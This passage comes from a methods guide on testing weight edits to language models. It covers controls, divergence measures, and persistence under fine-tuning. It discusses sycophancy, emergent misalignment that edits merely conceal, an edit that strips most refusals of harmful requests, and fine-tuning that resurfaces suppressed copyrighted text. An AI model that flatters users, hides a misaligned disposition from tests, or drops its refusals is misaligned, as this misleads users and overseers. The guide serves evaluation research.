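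The comparison also included a system prompt telling the model not to be overly agreeable. On Llama, the prompt lowered the rate more than pruning did in the first four rows, to 21.8% in the first, but the rate was still 79.2% when the user offered an argument. The prompt also cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 62.4% to 37.2%, so prompts need testing for side effects too.

For memorised text, shifting where the prompt starts serves a similar purpose, and Merullo and colleagues recovered some deleted text this way.

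### Compare with random changes of equal size

A random control tests whether the chosen direction matters or whether any disturbance would have the same effect. For each weight they pruned, Shapira and colleagues picked another at random from the same matrix and the same tenth of the magnitude range. Setting these random weights to zero left Llama's rate in the first row at 57.4%, so deleting 1,000 weights does not by itself explain the result.

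Low-curvature edits need two such controls, one matched for size and one for predicted damage, because a random change of the same size usually does more damage. In the two-by-two example, deleting the bottom row of W moves the weights by a length of 3.16 and raises the loss by a predicted 0.65. The average curvature of the four components is 1.375, so a random change of the same length would raise the loss by about ½ × 1.375 × 10 = 6.9 on average. If that control suppressed the behaviour, it might have done so only by breaking the model. A random change with the same predicted damage would have a length of only 0.97, which might be too small to have any effect. Beating both controls is therefore much better evidence than beating either one.

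### Measure the change on general text

If an edit raises the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, perplexity stays the same. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions includes both changes, so it better measures how much the edit changed the predictions. Perplexity shows whether they got worse.

The average divergence can be low even when an edit badly damages predictions on a few tokens. A mean of 0.01 per token could come from a divergence of 0.01 on every token, or from a divergence of 1 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. Those few tokens could include all the arithmetic in the text. Reporting the 99th percentile as well as the mean, with separate figures for conversation, code and mathematics, would distinguish the two cases. The test text must not overlap with the reference data used to estimate G and A, since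 the edit may preserve behaviour on that data better than on other text.

### Test the abilities most at risk

After an edit in flat directions, the obvious abilities to test are arithmetic and recall of rare facts, both of which suffered when Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature components. Plain sums test arithmetic better than word problems, which also depend on following instructions. A test of facts should separate rare facts from common ones and include some questions that supply the source text, to check that the model can still find answers in text.

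The number of questions limits what such tests can rule out. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 75%, each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a difference between two separately sampled scores must exceed about 8.5 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the two models' answers question by question helps, but "no significant loss" on 200 questions is still compatible with a loss that users would notice.

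### Check for behaviours that share weights

An edit can pass all these tests and still harm a useful behaviour closely related to its target. For sycophancy, that behaviour is changing an answer for good reason. Shapira and colleagues tested this by attributing claims to textbooks, experts and other sources that the prompt described as reliable. The examples they used to choose the weights included no such claims.

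Pruning also made the models less responsive to these sources. In Llama, it reduced the shift in the log-odds of the claimed answer by 35% when a user made a wrong claim and by 53% when a reliable source made a correct one, so by this measure it reduced useful updating more than sycophancy. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use context.

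Next, they repeated the selection of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, and compared the result with the original set.

| Compared with the weights selected for sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Updating on reliable sources | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Recalling facts | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The first row is the practical maximum, because selecting weights twice for the same behaviour does not give exactly the same set. The overlap between sycophancy and updating is a little under half of that maximum. Part of this overlap may reflect the question format. Both sets came from multiple-choice questions with a remark about one of the options, whereas the factual recall set used open questions with no remarks. A closer control would mention an option without vouching for it.

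If an edit can only set weights to zero, deleting a weight shared by sycophancy and updating affects both, while keeping it leaves part of the sycophancy in place. Avoiding the shared weights might not be enough to protect updating, since a weight outside the top 1,000 for updating could still matter for it.

An edit that can change weights by any amount has more freedom. Let s and r be the gradients of the sycophancy and updating measures, each scaled to length one. To first order, a weight change at right angles to r doesn't affect updating. If the cosine between s and r is 0.6, the best such change has 80% of the effect on sycophancy of an equally long step along s, but this falls to 31% if the cosine is 0.95. The number of shared weights doesn't determine the cosine, so it has to be measured separately.

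A K-FAC edit against sycophancy could preserve the model's ability to accept justified corrections by including conversations with such corrections in its reference data. If sycophancy and accepting justified corrections use the same high-curvature directions, the projection will then block much of the edit. Measuring the share of the sycophancy gradient that remains after the projection would show this before any training.

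Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar conflict when they trained models with preference training (DPO) instead of pruning them. They tested four models on four datasets, measuring how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely objects and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given a note with evidence.

Training only against giving in reduced it in 12 of the 16 cases, all on the three models other than Qwen3-8B. In 9 of those 12, the model also got worse at updating on evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, the rate of giving in fell by 33 percentage points, and the rate of justified corrections fell by 49 to 54 points. Some of the other losses were only a few points, and on PopQA the same model improved on both measures. Training both to resist giving in and to update on evidence still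 failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 cases.

Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and attention heads behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially, and that the behaviours' steering directions were partly aligned. Making the directions orthogonal before steering gave modest gains on TruthfulQA that depended on the model. This agrees with the pruning results, although neither study tried a curvature-based edit.

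Because of the same conflict, a model that rarely adopts any suggestion can score well on a sycophancy test. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Any report of reduced sycophancy should give both rates.

### Distinguish removal from concealment

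A model can stop showing a behaviour in ordinary tests while keeping most of what it needs to produce that behaviour. Nadaf (2026) looked for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice.

Nadaf found the relevant activation directions by running the original model on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in the residual stream gave a few directions for each of four subjects. These directions overlapped far more than expected by chance, and together they form the persona subspace.

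Nadaf then tried three weight edits after training, none of which removed the disposition:

- One tried to remove the general disposition while keeping the ability to portray a bad character. The ability fell more than the disposition did, but this test could have missed a moderate effect.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. This component was only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
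- The last one projected the persona directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

To test the last edit, Nadaf added the persona directions back into the activations at increasing strength and recorded the strength at which the model began to favour misaligned answers. This threshold was 0.15 both with and without the edit, though it should have risen if the edit had removed the disposition. Above the threshold, the edited model responded slightly more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

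This test is demanding for this kind of edit because the edit changes what some matrices write, while the test injects the directions from outside and checks whether later layers still react to them. An edit could stop a model from producing a signal by itself and still fail the test. The re-extracted directions are stronger evidence that the edit failed, because they show that the edited model still produced the signal. The edit may have missed some of the signal's sources.

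Intervening during training worked better. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the residual stream on every forward pass of fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method may have removed the capacity to play any bad character. Removing the directions only at inference from an already misaligned model eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

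Projecting the directions out of the weight gradients during training made no difference, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. Methods that project gradients may therefore fail, because training can still produce the behaviour in other ways when updates are kept out of a direction found in the activations.

Nadaf also found that the main weight directions shared by the misaligned models' fine-tuning updates had about seven times the total curvature of a random set of the same size. If their curvature is also high on general text, an edit confined to flat directions would largely miss them. Nadaf did not edit these directions after training, and all the results come from one model. The evidence that the three weight edits failed comes from the probabilities of prewritten answers, not from generated text, and it does not rule out that other weight edits could work.

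### Train the edited model further

People often fine-tune models that have already been edited. Glass and three colleagues tested two edits in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, the study mentioned earlier that built steering into the weights. One edit made answers shorter by adding a·d(dᵀW) to each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, where d is the direction that separates requests for brief answers from requests for long ones, and a is the edit's strength, which differs by layer.

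Glass and colleagues then trained every weight of five edited models in two separate ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions and answers. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 requests for a very brief summary.

| Model | Unedited | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Effect left after supervised fine-tuning |
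|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | −3% |

The last column is the remaining shortening divided by the original shortening. For Qwen, this is (30.8 − 26.8)/(30.8 − 17.1), or 29%. The edit lasted through reinforcement learning in all five models but lasted through supervised fine-tuning only in the three Llama models, so testing just one model would have been misleading.

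After the same reinforcement learning, answers averaged 95.9 tokens for the unedited models and 59.4 for the edited ones, so most of the lasting brevity came from the edit. Glass and colleagues do not report this control for brevity under supervised fine-tuning. That training could have shortened the Llama models' answers by itself, particularly in the two cases where they became shorter than before.

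A second edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate again to 61%, while reinforcement learning left it at 7%. This edit was less durable under supervised fine-tuning than the brevity edit, possibly because about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals, while few of the examples work against short answers. The experiment did not test this explanation by varying the number of opposing examples.

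In both cases the edit remained almost intact. Glass and colleagues used the length of dᵀW to measure how strongly each matrix W writes along d, and calculated how much of the edit's change to this length was reversed by training. The average over all 20 training runs was 0.4%. In the runs that combined the brevity edit with supervised fine-tuning, the reversal never exceeded 0.1%, even though SOLAR's answers returned to their full length.

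Further training can restore a behaviour while barely changing the edited weight. Suppose the behaviour depends on the sum of 1,000 weights, and an edit lowers one of them from 2 to 0. Training that restores the sum has the same gradient for every weight, so it can raise each by 0.002. The behaviour then returns completely, but the edited weight has recovered only 0.1% of its old value. Glass and colleagues did not trace how their models recovered. They suggest that the models recover the behaviour through other weights, in which case applying the same edit again would not help.

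A test of persistence therefore has to measure the behaviour again after further training and compare the result with an unedited model given the same training. Nobody seems to have run this test on a K-FAC edit, so such an edit could be more or less persistent than these edits.

### See whether memorised text and facts return

Deleted knowledge can return quickly. In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to stop it from completing a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret returned after one training step when the edit was to the attention layers' value matrix and after three when it was to the feedforward (MLP) block, compared with two for the unedited model.

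*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models made to forget something tend to recover it when fine-tuned on harmless data that does not contain it. Ideally, a model retrained from scratch without that material would not recover it, so it is the right comparison where retraining is feasible.

In a related effect, fine-tuning can make commercial models reproduce text that safety training had suppressed, rather than text that a weight edit had deleted. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models to expand plot summaries. The models then reproduced long passages from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

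Slow relearning does not prove removal either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on data that lacked some of the rules. The longer the network was fine-tuned, the longer it took to relearn the missing rules. For the lowest-level rules, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. A relearning test should therefore run until the curve levels off, and its results should include the whole curve instead of a single step count.

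Later edits can also weaken an earlier one. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B raised the model's loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. Two more edits, to unrelated concepts, lowered it to 4.85. A loss of 4.85 still corresponds to a probability below 1%, so the model had not effectively recovered the fact, but the change was large enough to justify repeating the test after every edit.

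There seems to be no published relearning test for the K-FAC deletion edit. Such a test matters more for this edit than for most, because one proposed remedy for the lost arithmetic is further training, which might also bring back the memorised text. One could train the edited model on half of the deleted passages and measure how much of the other half it recites. Training a separate copy of the edited model on ordinary mathematics problems would show whether restoring arithmetic also brings back the deleted passages.

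### What to report

A report of a successful edit should contain:

- the exact behaviour, the prompts and scoring rule used to measure it, and some complete outputs from before and after the edit
- the matrices changed, the size of the change, the curvature statistic, and the reference data behind it
- success rates in free text, with and without any template, on prompts unlike those used to build the edit
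- results for random changes of equal size and of equal divergence, and for a plain system prompt
- the number of settings tried for each method, and confirmation that the test prompts played no part in choosing among them
- the mean and 99th percentile of the divergence on held-out text, with perplexity before and after
- separate scores for simple sums, common facts, rare facts and instruction-following, with their margins of error
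- the effect on the nearest useful behaviour, such as accepting justified corrections
- an attempt to bring the behaviour back with trigger prompts or by adding its activation direction
- the behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning and after direct retraining, compared with an unedited model given the same training
- results for each model separately, including those on which the edit failed
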